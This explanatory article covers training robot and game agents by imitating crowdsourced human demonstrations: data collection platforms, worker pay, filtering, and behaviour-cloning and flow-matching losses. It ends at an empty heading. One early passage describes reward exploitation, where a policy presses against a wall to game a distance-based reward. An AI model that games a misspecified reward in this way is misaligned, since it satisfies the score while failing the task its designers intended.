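# Training agents to imitate people from large crowdsourced datasets: how it works and what imitators can and cannot learn

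## Imitation learning and crowd work

Imitation learning is a family of methods for training a machine to do a task by copying recordings of a demonstrator that can already do it. The demonstrator is usually a person but can be an existing control program. Researchers have used imitation learning to steer vans, guide robots through houses and teach language models to answer questions. The larger datasets hold tens of thousands of recordings, more than a laboratory's own staff could comfortably produce, so researchers turn to crowd work, in which many people, hired or volunteer, each do a small share of a big job over the internet. For about two decades, the best-known place to hire crowd workers was Amazon Mechanical Turk, which closed in September 2026.

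### One robot, one chair

In *Habitat-Web*, Ramrakhya, Undersander and colleagues (2022) had hired workers control a virtual robot inside three-dimensional scans of real buildings. Each worker received an instruction such as "Find and go to chair", watched through the robot's camera and pressed keys to control it. The six possible actions were to move forward 25 centimetres, turn 30 degrees left or right, tilt the camera 30 degrees up or down, and stop. An attempt succeeded if the robot stopped within a metre of a chair in at most 500 steps.

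The recording of one such attempt is called a *demonstration*. It records what the robot observed at each step and which action the person, called the *demonstrator*, chose. Attempts averaged 243 steps, so a single trip to a chair yields a couple of hundred pairs of a view and an action.

A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action, given what the robot has observed so far. If the robot sees a corridor and an open door on the left, the policy might assign 60% to moving forward and 30% to turning left, and divide the remaining 10% among the other four actions. In current work, the policy is usually a neural network.

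*Behaviour cloning* is the simplest way to get a policy from demonstrations. Engineers run the network on the recorded views and repeatedly adjust it to put more probability on the key the demonstrator pressed. This is ordinary supervised learning, like training a network to name objects in photographs, but with key presses instead of names. The resulting model is called an *imitator*. Training does not use the one-metre rule. It scores the network on how well it predicts the person's next key, regardless of whether a robot under its control would reach the chair.

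*Reinforcement learning* starts from the one-metre rule instead. Someone writes a *reward function*, which scores states or actions and so states what the robot should achieve. Here it could be 1 for stopping within a metre of a chair and 0 for everything else. The policy then acts in the simulator, more or less at random to begin with, and the training algorithm raises the probability of actions that led to higher scores. Nobody demonstrates anything. (There is also a hybrid, inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from demonstrations to a reward function that would explain them.)

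### Why copy people when a reward would do

A reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise takes one line to write, and a policy that maximises it can go beyond what the demonstrators did. But it gives no guidance until the robot has succeeded at least once, so engineers add partial credit, which is hard to get right. If they reward the robot for reducing its straight-line distance to the chair, it may learn to press against a wall that has the chair on the other side.

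One of the reinforcement learning systems that Ramrakhya and colleagues compared with their own used a more careful scheme. The robot earned credit for covering new floor area until the target came into view, and then for getting closer to it. This is sensible, but a person looking for lost keys searches more subtly, glancing into the bathroom but checking the living room thoroughly, and opening drawers in one room but not in another. The team calls turning all of this into a score "unintuitive and frustrating" even for specialists, and every revision of the score requires another round of training. A person who demonstrates the search supplies the same knowledge without having to state it.

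In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) add that optimisation can exploit a badly written reward in ways its designer never intended. They also note that a physical robot working near people cannot safely explore by trying actions to find out which are bad.

Reinforcement learning can also struggle to reach a first success. In a harder version of the chair task, the robot has to find an object, pick it up, find a piece of furniture and put the object on top, all in a building it has no map of. It has nine actions, some of which turn it by only five degrees, and people needed 932 steps on average. A policy that chooses actions at random will produce any particular sequence of ten about once in 3.5 billion tries. Many different sequences would complete the task, which improves the odds, but over several hundred steps the chance of success is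 still negligible. Ramrakhya and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning policy on this task with partial credit for exploring and for approaching the target. Its success rate stayed at 0% when the objects were in new positions, whereas an imitator trained on about 9,500 demonstrations reached roughly 18%.

The team was mainly interested in imitation and made one attempt at reinforcement learning, with rewards borrowed from the simpler navigation task. Agents trained with reinforcement learning did learn to find chairs. The result is therefore good evidence that trial and error can fail to get started on an everyday chore, but much weaker evidence that no reward design would have worked.

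Gammelli and colleagues advise against imitation in some circumstances. They suggest that reinforcement learning may work better if a good simulator makes attempts easy and safe, and that imitation may disappoint if the demonstrators are poor or inconsistent. The object-moving task complicates the first point, because it took place entirely in a simulator, and easy attempts help only if some of them earn a reward worth learning from.

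### Labelling as imitation

The copying is obvious with robots, but the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in *How common is imitation?* (2016) that it is just as present in more ordinary machine learning. He observed that few people in the field said they worked on imitation, though most were doing it. An object recogniser copies the people who labelled its photographs, a translation system copies translators, and a transcription system copies the typists who wrote down the speech.

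An image recogniser trained on people's labels learns to predict the labeller's answer, which usually matches what is in the picture but sometimes doesn't. If the labellers consistently tag huskies as wolves, training pushes the recogniser towards "wolf", and a test on more of their labels will mark that answer correct.

Christiano's main exception was reinforcement learning, though even there the difficulty of defining rewards was already drawing researchers towards imitation. Game-playing programs were another exception, because they optimise an external score such as winning, but a recent Go program had learned by copying experts. Christiano also granted that "imitation" is not necessarily a useful way to think about labelling. But the essay was about whether people can keep control of AI systems, and in that respect the two kinds of training looked alike to him. He worried less that they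 would become dangerous when applied to harder tasks than that they would stop working, at which point developers would replace them or add something else.

For someone building a working robot, imitation differs from image recognition because the imitator's actions affect what it sees next. In the chair task, every key press determines the next view, whereas a recogniser's answer about one photograph doesn't affect which photograph follows. If the demonstrator turned right at the end of the hall and the imitator turns left, it must choose its next action in a room that may not appear anywhere in the recordings. Gammelli and colleagues list this among the main differences between imitation and standard supervised learning, which assumes that training examples and the cases met in use come from the same source. An imitator's own choices can break that assumption. They also note that a robot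 can't copy some demonstrated actions because a human arm can make movements that a robot arm can't.

### A van that learned from its driver

Engineers ran into the problem of unfamiliar views very early. ALVINN, short for Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network, was a small network that Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University to steer a converted Chevrolet van. Pomerleau explained in *ALVINN* that the first version, from 1988, trained on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, each paired with the turn that would bring the van back to the centre. The network then drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus. Although ALVINN is a standard example of early behaviour cloning, this version did not copy a driver, and learning from a human at the wheel was still only a plan.

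Two years later, Pomerleau had carried it out. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990) reported a network that learned to drive in under five minutes by imitating a human driver. As Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes, a person drove the van at about four miles an hour while a camera took 30 by 32 pixel pictures, and the network learned to match each picture to the direction in which the person was steering. The network had five units in its middle layer and fewer than 5,000 connections.

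Pomerleau saw two ways this could go wrong. A competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the recordings would contain no examples of getting back from the edge, where the network would eventually drift. A long straight stretch would also fill the training set with near-identical pictures, until the network lost what it had learned about bends and always went straight.

To solve the first problem, software created the missing situations. It shifted each camera picture sideways to make 14 more, seven to each side in steps of 25 centimetres, as though the van had strayed, and adjusted the driver's steering direction to match. To address the second problem, Pomerleau kept a stock of 200 pictures and replaced 15 at a time. Ten of the 15 he discarded came from those the network already handled best. About 50 rounds were enough, so about 50 frames of real driving became roughly 750 training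 examples. In 14 out of every 15 examples, the correct steering came partly from geometry and not from the driver alone.

Networks trained in this way drove the van at up to 20 miles an hour, its top speed, on a dirt track, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway. Each kind of road had its own network, and runs covered up to half a mile, ending where the road ended or at a difficult intersection. The sideways shift worked because simple geometry was enough to draw the displaced road and calculate the right correction, which is not the case for a robot that has wandered into the wrong room.

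More complicated tasks therefore needed more human data, which accumulated slowly. When Ramrakhya and colleagues surveyed the field in 2022, they put the largest existing sets of human demonstrations, on simulated or real robots, at 3,000 to 10,000. One set of human routes through simulated houses had about 700. They knew of only one much larger set, with around 600,000 demonstrations, which its makers had not released. They collected 92,000 demonstrations themselves, all from workers on Mechanical Turk.

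### The marketplace

Amazon launched Mechanical Turk in late 2005. Businesses and researchers, called requesters, could post small tasks for a fee, and approved workers could pick them up. The name comes from an 18th-century chess-playing machine with a human player hidden inside. According to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026), a typical task paid a few cents and involved labelling data, transcribing a recording or answering a survey. Amazon's documentation advertised more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries, but this figure gives little idea of how many were active.

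Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, describes the same market from a worker's perspective. Kauffman relied on it as a full-time job after an illness made it necessary to work from home, and recalls doing surveys, content moderation, government work and AI training. A few institutions followed fair-pay guidelines, but the work was usually underpaid.

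Labels suited this arrangement well because a worker needs only a picture and a box to type in, and can finish in seconds. Recording a whole behaviour requires more of both the worker and the website, because the worker has to be able to act and see the consequences. *Habitat-Web* ran the simulated building inside the worker's web browser at 20 frames a second, and saved the sequence of key presses when the worker clicked "Submit". This way, the requester bought several hundred connected decisions instead of a single judgement, and the worker needed no robot, laboratory or expertise in robotics.

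The Next Web cites Swiss research from 2023 which estimated that as many as 46% of the marketplace's workers relied on AI models to do their jobs for them. If a worker gives a writing task to a chatbot, the dataset records the chatbot's behaviour, and a model trained on that data learns to imitate the chatbot instead of a person.

Amazon announced in August 2026 that it would shut down Mechanical Turk, citing only a routine assessment of its products. Amazon's *FAQs* (2026) confirm that the service closed permanently on 30 September 2026 and that the company's own data-labelling tools lost access to its workers on the same date. Demand for human data continues, and firms such as Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific now recruit people to train models. The Next Web says the newer firms offer curated workforces and expert annotation instead of an open crowd paid by the click.

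## Collecting demonstrations from many people

A person can steer a wheeled robot through a house with a few keys, because the robot has only a handful of possible actions. A robot arm is harder to control because its hand has to reach a particular point at a particular angle, and a person picking up a cup adjusts position and angle together. To collect demonstrations of these movements from a crowd, researchers have to use a controller that people already own or put a robot where passersby can use it.

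### Phones, joysticks and puppet arms

*ROBOTURK* (Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) lets workers control a simulated robot arm with an iPhone. Roboticists call controlling a robot from a distance *teleoperation*, whether the robot is real or simulated. A worker watches the arm on a website and moves the phone through the air. The phone tracks its own position and tilt with its camera and motion sensors, and a server moves the robot's hand to match. The phone vibrates when the arm touches something. The simulation runs on cloud machines, so the worker doesn't need a powerful computer.

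Eight students tried the phone and three other controllers on a task of sorting objects into bins. They averaged 151 seconds with a keyboard, 113 with a 3D mouse (a small joystick that also twists), 90 with the phone and 79 with a virtual reality controller. The difference between the phone and virtual reality could be due to chance. Each key on a keyboard moves the hand along a single axis, so the recordings fill up with right-angled detours that nobody would make by hand, and an imitator would learn those too. People in California could still finish their tasks when the simulator ran in a data centre in China, though they took 24 to 28 seconds longer on average.

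*COBALT* (Agarwal, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to Android phones and let several people share one graphics processor. It estimates that sharing each processor among four users cuts the computing cost of 1,000 demonstrations from $7.67 to $1.92. The estimate leaves out the users' pay and assumes that each person records 120 demonstrations an hour. At that rate, 1,000 demonstrations take more than eight hours of work, which would usually cost far more than the computing.

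*RoboCrowd* (Mirchandani, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) brought the crowd to a real robot instead. The robot, called ALOHA, has two pairs of arms. A person moves one pair by hand, and the second pair copies the movement. The team fenced in the second pair with clear plastic, added an alarm for near-collisions and left the robot in a university café for two weeks with a tablet to explain it. Volunteers could see the objects directly, which helps with precise work, but only one person could use the robot at a time.

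| System | Demonstrators | Robot | What they collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTurk, by Mandlekar and colleagues | Remote contractors | Simulated arm | 2,218 successful demonstrations, 137.5 hours |
| RoboCrowd, by Mirchandani and colleagues | 231 café visitors | Real robot with two working arms | 817 sessions of mixed content |
| COBALT, by Agarwal and colleagues | More than 50 novices in nine countries | Mostly a simulated single arm | 7,510 demonstrations, 50.6 hours |

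The COBALT dataset has over three times as many demonstrations as RoboTurk's but well under half the hours, because its demonstrations average 24 seconds and RoboTurk's nearly four minutes. A demonstration can be as short as the five seconds or so it takes to lift a cube, so the number of demonstrations is a poor measure of how much behaviour a dataset contains. Both datasets were collected quickly. RoboTurk's contractors needed only 22 hours of running time, because several worked at once, and COBALT's novices needed five days. About a tenth of the COBALT dataset came from the team's own study of controllers.

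### Teaching strangers the task

People who have never moved a robot arm need practice, unlike workers who label photographs, who need only a sentence of instruction. The two most recent of these projects differed in how much practice they provided. Mirchandani and colleagues tried their system on ten people and found that newcomers wanted to start immediately, without watching a video or reading instructions, so they cut the tutorial to under a minute. In the tutorial, a visitor squeezed the grippers to begin, touched the table gently with each arm, and put the arms back on their rests to finish.

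COBALT's course is longer. Learners first guide the gripper to targets that appear at random and line up a beam with a circle. They then repeat this against the clock and trace increasingly thin lines. To test the course, Agarwal and colleagues randomly assigned six of 12 participants to take it before the real tasks. The trained group finished faster and restarted less often, and both differences were very unlikely to be due to chance if each attempt is treated as independent. But with six people in each group, one or two unusually skilled participants could account for part of the gap.

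Practice sessions can also be used to screen people. In the café, people who moved smoothly through the tutorial were more likely to give consistently good demonstrations afterwards, although the relationship was loose. Asking people how well they did was less helpful. Those who rated themselves low did tend to produce poor recordings, but recordings from those who rated themselves high ranged from poor to excellent.

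### Sweets and leaderboards

The café volunteers could keep any sweets they got the robot to fetch, which let Mirchandani and colleagues test what motivates people. On the first day, the robot stood in front of two similar bins, one holding Hi-Chews and the other Tootsie Rolls. Visitors spent twice as long on the Hi-Chews, which 81% of people had preferred in a separate survey of 16, so the reward clearly mattered to them.

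Later the team offered Hi-Chews both in an open bin and in a closed zip bag, which the robot had to unzip and then reseal. Visitors spent over four times as long on the bag, even though the sweets were the same. Part of the difference arose because opening a bag takes longer, and the researchers measured time rather than attempts. But nobody had to choose the bag, so it seems that many people liked the challenge.

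Visitors who looked at the leaderboard recorded more and better demonstrations, but the leaderboard may not have been the cause. They chose to look at it, and keen people may be both more curious about their ranking and more willing to practise. Showing the leaderboard to a random half of the visitors would be a fairer test of its effect.

Volunteers also do not always work on the tasks they are given. They spent only 54% of their time on the tasks the researchers had set and 36% on free play, such as trying to unwrap a sweet with the robot's grippers. The tutorial took up the rest.

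### Deciding what to keep

The most basic check is whether the task got done. RoboTurk's contractors made 3,224 attempts, and the team threw out almost a third as failures. This check is easy in a simulator, where software can detect whether, say, a can is in the bin.

Mandlekar and colleagues then used the successful recordings to help a robot learn by reinforcement learning, rather than training a policy to copy the workers' movements. They started practice attempts from points along the demonstrations, so the robot sometimes began with the can already in its grip and was close to earning the reward. On a scale that ran to 1,000, policies trained without demonstrations scored 0 on both tasks. With 1,000 demonstrations, the average scores were 641 for putting a can in a bin and 775 for fitting a nut on a peg.

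Results did not improve steadily with more demonstrations. On the nut task, ten demonstrations gave a better average than 100 did (663 against 575), and in every setting some of the ten training runs failed completely. The experiment is convincing evidence that some demonstrations are much better than none, but weaker evidence that 1,000 are much better than 100.

A recording can pass a success test even if the person knocks the can over twice and wanders about before completing the task. COBALT therefore measures each recording as it comes in. The measurements include how long the attempt took, how far the hand travelled and turned, how jerkily it moved and how much delay the network connection added. Agarwal and colleagues built the training set from the half of the recordings with the shortest paths.

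They trained four standard kinds of imitator on the remaining data. The best of the four succeeded every time at lifting a cube, 94% of the time at putting a banana in a drawer and 50% of the time at a small assembly task. On a kitchen task (putting bread in a pot, moving the pot to the stove and operating the switch), the best succeeded only 12% of the time, even though this task had by far the most hours of data. The team credits the filter for the good results, but they didn't train a policy on the unfiltered recordings, so it is unclear how much the filter helped.

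Path length can also be misleading. In the team's comparison of controllers, people using keyboards produced shorter paths than people using phones, because a phone picks up every tremor of the hand, but the keyboard users were the slowest.

Mirchandani and colleagues had people score the recordings moment by moment. The top score of 3 meant smooth movement with no more than two retries. A score of 2 meant up to four retries, or a small slip such as grabbing two sweets. A stretch scored 1 if the person needed more than four retries, dropped a sweet on the table or did the task very differently from the researchers' own demonstrations, for instance with the other arm. Free play scored 0.

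The rule about the other arm is meant to keep style consistent. Picking up a sweet with the left arm isn't a mistake, but if half the recordings use the left arm and half the right, a network trained on too few of them may learn to start with one arm and drift towards the other. Crowds produce a lot of this variation because each newcomer works out a method independently.

The café team trained some policies only on expert demonstrations and others on a plain mixture of expert and crowd recordings. The mixture did worse on four of the six tasks. On the Hi-Chew bin, success fell from 37.5% to 27.5%. Training on the mixture first and then on expert recordings alone worked better. It raised Hi-Chew success to 42.5% and beat the expert-only policy on four of the six tasks. Each policy had only 40 trials, though, so its lead over the expert-only policy on the Hi-Chew bin was just two successes.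 The crowd data did worst on a jelly bean dispenser, where visitors' methods were especially varied and both ways of using their recordings did much worse than leaving them out.

Both mixtures included task recordings of every score from 1 to 3, so the experiment doesn't show what filtering by score would have done. A strict filter might have removed useful examples of people recovering from mistakes. Some of the policies learned from the crowd to grasp again after a miss, which the experts rarely needed to do and their recordings didn't contain. Pomerleau had the same problem with the van, because its driver never strayed far enough to demonstrate a recovery. A rule that keeps only the shortest paths will tend to discard the recordings in which somebody missed and tried again.

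### Ten answers to the same question

Most variety in crowd data comes from different people acting in different situations, which makes it hard for a network to learn which differences matter. *CrowdMAPS* (Song, Chandirasekar and colleagues, 2026) instead asks many people about the same situation. An expert first records the job by operating a real robot arm. Software then rebuilds the scene in 3D at each decision point, such as just before the robot reaches for a cube. Remote helpers open the scene in a web browser, drag a virtual gripper to another position from which the job could sensibly continue, and submit that position. The robot never carries out their suggestions.

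The 47 helpers came from university mailing lists and social media, and 37 of them had no experience with robot arms. A typical submission took 7 to 12 seconds. Training policies on ten actions for each decision point instead of one raised average success from 38.7% to 74.2%. The gains were largest where there were several good ways to proceed, as in a task where the robot had to sort two coloured cubes and could start with either.

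A single recording of that task might show the expert reaching for the red cube. It doesn't show that the yellow cube would have been just as good, or that the gripper could have come down a centimetre to the left. The network has to infer this from other recordings, in which the cubes are in different places. Ten answers for the same arrangement of cubes show the range of good actions directly.

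Song and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. During training, each example pushes the network's settings in some direction, namely the direction that makes the recorded action more probable. If the situation allows several good actions, the push depends partly on which one the demonstrator happened to choose. Suppose that training uses the average push from *K* actions in each situation. The variance of the push, a measure of how erratic it is, is then

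variance = *A* / *K* + *S*

where *A* is the variance among good actions in the same situation, averaged over situations, and *S* is the variance between one situation and another. With *K* = 10, the first part shrinks by nine tenths and training becomes steadier, while the average push stays the same. The second part doesn't shrink at all. Extra answers can't make up for situations that the robot has never visited.

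The derivation applies only loosely. It assumes that the ten actions are independent draws from everything a good demonstrator might do, but the researchers accepted only actions that fitted a strategy they had chosen beforehand. In a more persuasive second experiment, they replaced the helpers' answers with random variations on the expert's action, matched to the spread of the real answers. There were still ten actions per decision point, but success averaged only 43.3%, and in several cases it fell as the number of demonstrations grew. Most of the benefit therefore came from people's knowledge of which actions would work.

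A researcher inspected every submission to see whether it followed the chosen strategy, matched the instruction and was physically safe. The share that passed ranged from 98% for lining up a peg with a hole to 51% for a task involving a drawer. Someone also had to supply a computer model of each object by hand.

The team compared the method with recording more expert demonstrations. With about the same amount of robot time, training on the helpers' answers worked better on all five tasks, for example 88% against 52% on sorting. But reaching the same performance took roughly one and a half times as much human time, so the method makes sense when robots are scarce and people are plentiful. Because the robot never carried out the alternative actions, the dataset also has no recordings of what happens after them.

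### Filming the housework

By 2026 companies were recording human behaviour on a far larger scale, without using robots. People strap a phone or a small camera to their heads and film their own hands as they cook, clean or sew. Yang's *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* describes Micro1, a Californian company with about 4,000 filmers in 71 countries. Each receives headgear, instructions and a list of chores, and has to send in at least ten hours of video a week. Together they supply more than 160,000 hours a month, over 1,000 times what RoboTurk's contractors recorded in total. A vice president at Micro1 told Yang that robots would probably need billions of hours.

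The buyers are robot makers and AI labs. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that the start-up Memories.ai sells its gig workers' videos to three frontier AI labs, among other customers. Other companies collect their own data. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026) describes a plan by the retailer JD.com to collect ten million hours of data in two years from up to 600,000 people. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, pays members of the public through an app called Index, and its founder said in October that they had uploaded 37.5 million videos.

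An industry analyst told Yang that this work pays $5 to $20 an hour, depending on the region, but some people earn much less. A woman in Chennai who films herself slicing mangoes told Dawn (2026) that she gets 250 rupees (just over $2) for an hour of video. A seamstress whom 易 interviewed receives an extra ten yuan (about $1.40) an hour for wearing a camera while she does her normal job. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) features Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons in an Indian textile factory for $90 a month. She had worn a camera three times before a reporter explained what it was for, and she said nobody had told her anything about it.

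The advertised rate can also be misleading, because companies pay only for footage they accept. One Chinese platform offers 20 yuan per valid hour, or up to 45 with daily bonuses, and renting the camera costs 19 to 39 yuan a day. The founder of Objectways, another supplier, told Yang that only about half of what contractors send in is usable. If the same were true on the Chinese platform, someone who rented a camera and filmed for four hours would earn 40 yuan before bonuses and have 1 to 21 yuan left after paying for the camera.

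A more basic problem for the buyer is that head-camera video contains no commands for an imitator to copy, because the demonstrator used no controller. Engineers have to estimate from the pictures where the hands went, then convert this into movements that a robot with different arms, different fingers and a camera at a different height can make. The video also doesn't record force or touch, which 易 names as one of the main limits of this kind of data. A video of somebody holding an egg, for example, gives little sign of how hard they are squeezing.

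Preparing the footage may cost several times as much as filming it. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) puts preparation at 500 to 700 yuan an hour and filming at about 100. The figures come second-hand from an unnamed industry expert, so they are rough at best.

Video still appears to help. Nvidia, which sells chips and software to robot makers, used over 400,000 hours of it to train its GR00T 2 model. According to 易, the model's average progress across 72 tasks rose from 50% to 70%. Nvidia had earlier reported that adding more than 20,000 hours of video improved success by over 50% on tasks such as rolling up T-shirts. But video alone may not be enough. EconoTimes notes that the earlier project, EgoScale, also used matched recordings of people and robots doing the same things, followed by further training on a robot. For now, chore videos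 seem to make robot demonstrations more useful, but people still have to collect those demonstrations.

### Answers written by a chatbot

Crowd workers can have a chatbot write their answers to questions, but they have to film a kitchen or wave a phone themselves. The Swiss university EPFL estimated in 2023 that up to 46% of workers on Mechanical Turk used chatbots this way. Chatbots have become far better since then, and the figure is a poor guide to how common the practice is among the people data firms recruit today.

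The checks that catch careless robot demonstrations are of little use against workers who submit a chatbot's answers. Carelessness shows up in a robot recording as a long path, jerky hand movements or a can on the floor. A chatbot's reply is usually fluent, on topic and free of spelling mistakes, so a reviewer looking for careless work is likely to approve it. Paying only for accepted answers discourages sloppiness, but it may also encourage workers to use a chatbot.

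Robot data collected through a web browser could become vulnerable too, because AI agents can now press keys and drag a virtual gripper. Song and colleagues suggest replacing the crowd with a model that understands images and text and can propose alternative actions, as long as something checks that the robot could carry them out. This is a reasonable way to get more training data if the researchers know the data comes from a model. If paid helpers secretly use a model, the researchers will mistake ten answers from that model for the judgement of ten people, and the data will lack the independence that Song and colleagues' variance argument relies on.

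## Training a policy to copy recorded actions

Behaviour cloning turns the filtered demonstrations into a policy by making a single number, the loss, as small as possible. For their chair-finding robot, Ramrakhya and colleagues used this sum:

loss = Σ −log π_θ(*a* | *o*)

Here *o* is what the robot observed at one step, and *a* is the action the worker chose. The policy is π, and π_θ(*a* | *o*) is the probability it gives to that action after that observation. θ stands for all the network's adjustable numbers, and Σ means summing over every step of every demonstration. In practice, *o* often includes earlier views, because one picture of a corridor doesn't show which rooms the robot has already searched.

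The negative logarithm turns the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action into a penalty, which is zero when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the best θ is the one that makes the whole set of recorded choices most probable.

### One key press

Suppose the robot has only three actions, and the network assigns a probability of 50% to moving forward, 30% to turning left and 20% to turning right. The demonstrator turned left, so the penalty is −log 0.3, or 1.20. The penalty would have been 0.11 if the network had assigned 90% to turning left, and 4.61 if it had assigned 1%.

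The network produces a raw score for each action, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. Calculus shows that the score for the recorded action should rise in proportion to the probability it lacked (0.7), and the other two should fall in proportion to the probabilities they had (0.5 and 0.2). Changing the scores by exactly these amounts would raise "left" to 56% and cut "forward" to 28% and "right" to 15%. Real training takes much smaller steps, because the same θ produces the scores for every other view, and a big correction for this one could make the predictions for others worse.

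People also act differently in the same situation. If 100 workers face the same view and 70 turn left while 30 turn right, the average penalty is lowest, at 0.61, when the policy gives the two turns probabilities of 70% and 30%. An ideal imitator therefore reproduces the proportions in the crowd rather than always making the most popular choice. Since even this imitator has a loss above zero, a high loss can mean either a poor network or a varied group of people.

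### Steering round a tree

Key presses come from a short list, but steering angles and joint positions can take any value in a range. The simplest way to train a network on these continuous actions is to have it output one number and penalise the squared difference from the demonstrator's number.

Suppose a car is heading for a tree, and half the demonstrators steered left, recorded as −1, while half steered right, recorded as +1. A policy that outputs +1 has a squared error of 0 on half the recordings and 4 on the other half, for an average of 2. A policy that outputs 0 has a squared error of 1 on every recording, which is the lowest average possible, but it drives the car straight into the tree.

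A single driver who always passes on the left wouldn't cause this problem, but a crowd easily can, because some people pass on the left and others on the right. More data doesn't help, since the average steering only gets closer to zero. CrowdMAPS collected ten answers for the same situation, but if five went each way, a policy trained this way would still steer toward the trunk.

One remedy is to divide the steering range into bins and train with the logarithmic penalty. The policy can then assign a probability of about 50% each to hard left and hard right, and almost zero to straight ahead. When the car drives, software draws a bin according to these probabilities.

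A similar problem can arise when an action has several parts. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building things, with the ordinary keyboard and mouse. Their original design chose each key independently. They give the example of a moment when half of all players move forward and attack, while the other half move left and drop an item. An independent design can do no better than give each of the four actions a 50% chance. It then produces 16 combinations equally often, including doing nothing, although players use only two of them.

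Twenty buttons and 121 mouse movements can be combined in more than 120 million ways. Baker and colleagues reduced this to about 8,600 combinations by grouping keys that have no effect when pressed together, such as forward and back, and choosing the direction of the mouse separately. An agent that chose each button independently made similar progress in the game but stood idle far more often, even though the team had removed every idle frame from its training data.

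*Pixels to Play* (Yue, Green and colleagues, 2025) avoids the long list in another way. Its game-playing policy picks the parts of an action one after another, and each choice depends on the parts already picked. This can represent any mixture of habits, but the network has to run once for each part.

### From noise to an action

Bins work less well for a robot arm. Splitting each of 14 joint positions into 11 bins would give about 380 trillion combinations, and bins that coarse would still make the movements jerky. Many robot policies therefore use diffusion or flow matching, two related methods also used to generate images.

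A *diffusion policy* turns random numbers into an action. During training, software adds a random amount of noise to a recorded action, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy action and the observation. To act, the policy starts with pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the noise it predicts until an action remains.

*Flow matching* simplifies the route from noise to action to a straight line. For each training example, software draws a random number *z* and picks a point *s* between 0 (the start of the line) and 1 (the end). It then blends the noise with the recorded action:

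*x* = (1 − *s*)*z* + *s* *a*

The network receives the blend *x*, the position *s* and the observation *o*, and predicts the direction of travel, *a* − *z*. The loss is the squared error of this prediction. To produce an action, the policy starts from fresh noise, then repeatedly predicts the direction from its current point and moves a short way in that direction.

Squared error produces an average here too, but only over the recordings that could have led to the current blend. In the tree example, the blend starts as pure noise, which carries no information about which way the driver steered. If *x* is 0.3 halfway along, the chance that it came from a driver who steered right is about 77%. If *x* is still 0.3 four-fifths of the way along, the chance is over 99.99%. The predicted direction therefore points more and more clearly towards +1. A start on the other side of zero leads to −1, so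 the car goes left and right about equally often and almost never goes straight.

In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) use this loss for a two-armed robot. Researchers use the names "diffusion" and "flow matching" loosely, and this team calls its networks diffusion transformers although the loss is flow matching. They have released 3,553 hours of teleoperated demonstrations covering 195 tasks, but they compared designs on an internal collection of 7,000 hours.

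A robot trained with a suitable loss can still perform poorly. In one comparison, Allshire and colleagues kept the loss, the data and the main networks the same and changed only how information from the camera images reached the part of the model that generates actions. Average success on three household tasks was 0% with one connection and 32.8% with another. Even the better version turned all the mugs upright in only 1% of trials.

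### Predicting a run of actions

The most successful diffusion transformer in that study takes about 37 milliseconds to generate an output in ten small steps, but the robot needs a new command every 33 milliseconds. The robot can keep moving because each output contains 30 commands, enough for one second.

In *action chunking*, the policy predicts a short run of future actions and carries it out before using a new view. During training, the target for each recorded view is the run of actions starting at that step. For example, the target for step 100 is actions 100 to 129, and the target for step 101 is actions 101 to 130. Flow matching treats each chunk as one list of numbers and blends the whole list with noise at once, so the network learns which actions belong together in a sequence. If people in the recordings swerve left or right around a tree, the network learns complete swerves in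 each direction.

Two successive chunks may still conflict, with the first moving the robot left and the second moving it right. Allshire and colleagues reduce this risk by computing the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. They give the network the commands already on their way to the robot as the fixed start of the next chunk, and the network has to continue from them.

Chunking is also useful in games. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on more than 1,000 video games and had it predict 16 actions from a single picture. They found that this made its behaviour more consistent from moment to moment than predicting one action at a time.

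### Pauses and corridors

Minecraft players pause to think, wait or step away, and 35% of their actions consist of pressing nothing and leaving the mouse still. Baker and colleagues found that early versions of their imitator were idle far more often, frequently more than 95% of the time. One likely reason is that the view barely changes when the policy does nothing, so it makes the same choice again.

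The team deleted idle frames from the training data, and the agents crafted more. Deleting only runs of three or more idle frames worked slightly better than deleting all of them, but the team discovered this after training its largest models. Data with no idle frames contains no examples of deliberate waiting, which players sometimes need to do.

Magne and colleagues had the same problem and used a coarser filter. They kept a stretch of video only if the player took an action in at least half of its time steps. This reduced 71,000 hours of recordings to about 40,000.

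Long runs of the same action cause a different difficulty. A robot going down a corridor may move forward 20 times in a row, and a network can predict most of those steps by always answering "forward". The important decision comes when the demonstrator turns into a doorway, but it is only one step among many. *Inflection weighting*, which Ramrakhya and colleagues adopted from earlier work on navigation, gives extra weight to each step at which the action differs from the previous one:

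loss = Σ *w* × (−log π_θ(*a* | *o*))

For a step where the action changes,

*w* = total number of actions / number of changes

For every other step, *w* = 1. Suppose 60 of a dataset's 240 actions are changes. Each change then has a weight of 4, so the changes have a total weight of 240 and the other steps have a total of 180. Without weighting, the changes would make up only a quarter of the total. The formula gives the changes more than half the total weight, however rare they are.

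Ramrakhya and colleagues report that this worked better than plain behaviour cloning, but the policy is no longer trained to match people's real habits. If 5% of workers turn at a certain point in the corridor and the rest carry on, giving turns a weight of 4 raises the target probability of turning to about 17%. Deleting pauses distorts the proportions in a similar way. Both corrections make the policy a less faithful copy of people but help the robot or player get more done.

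### Guessing the missing actions

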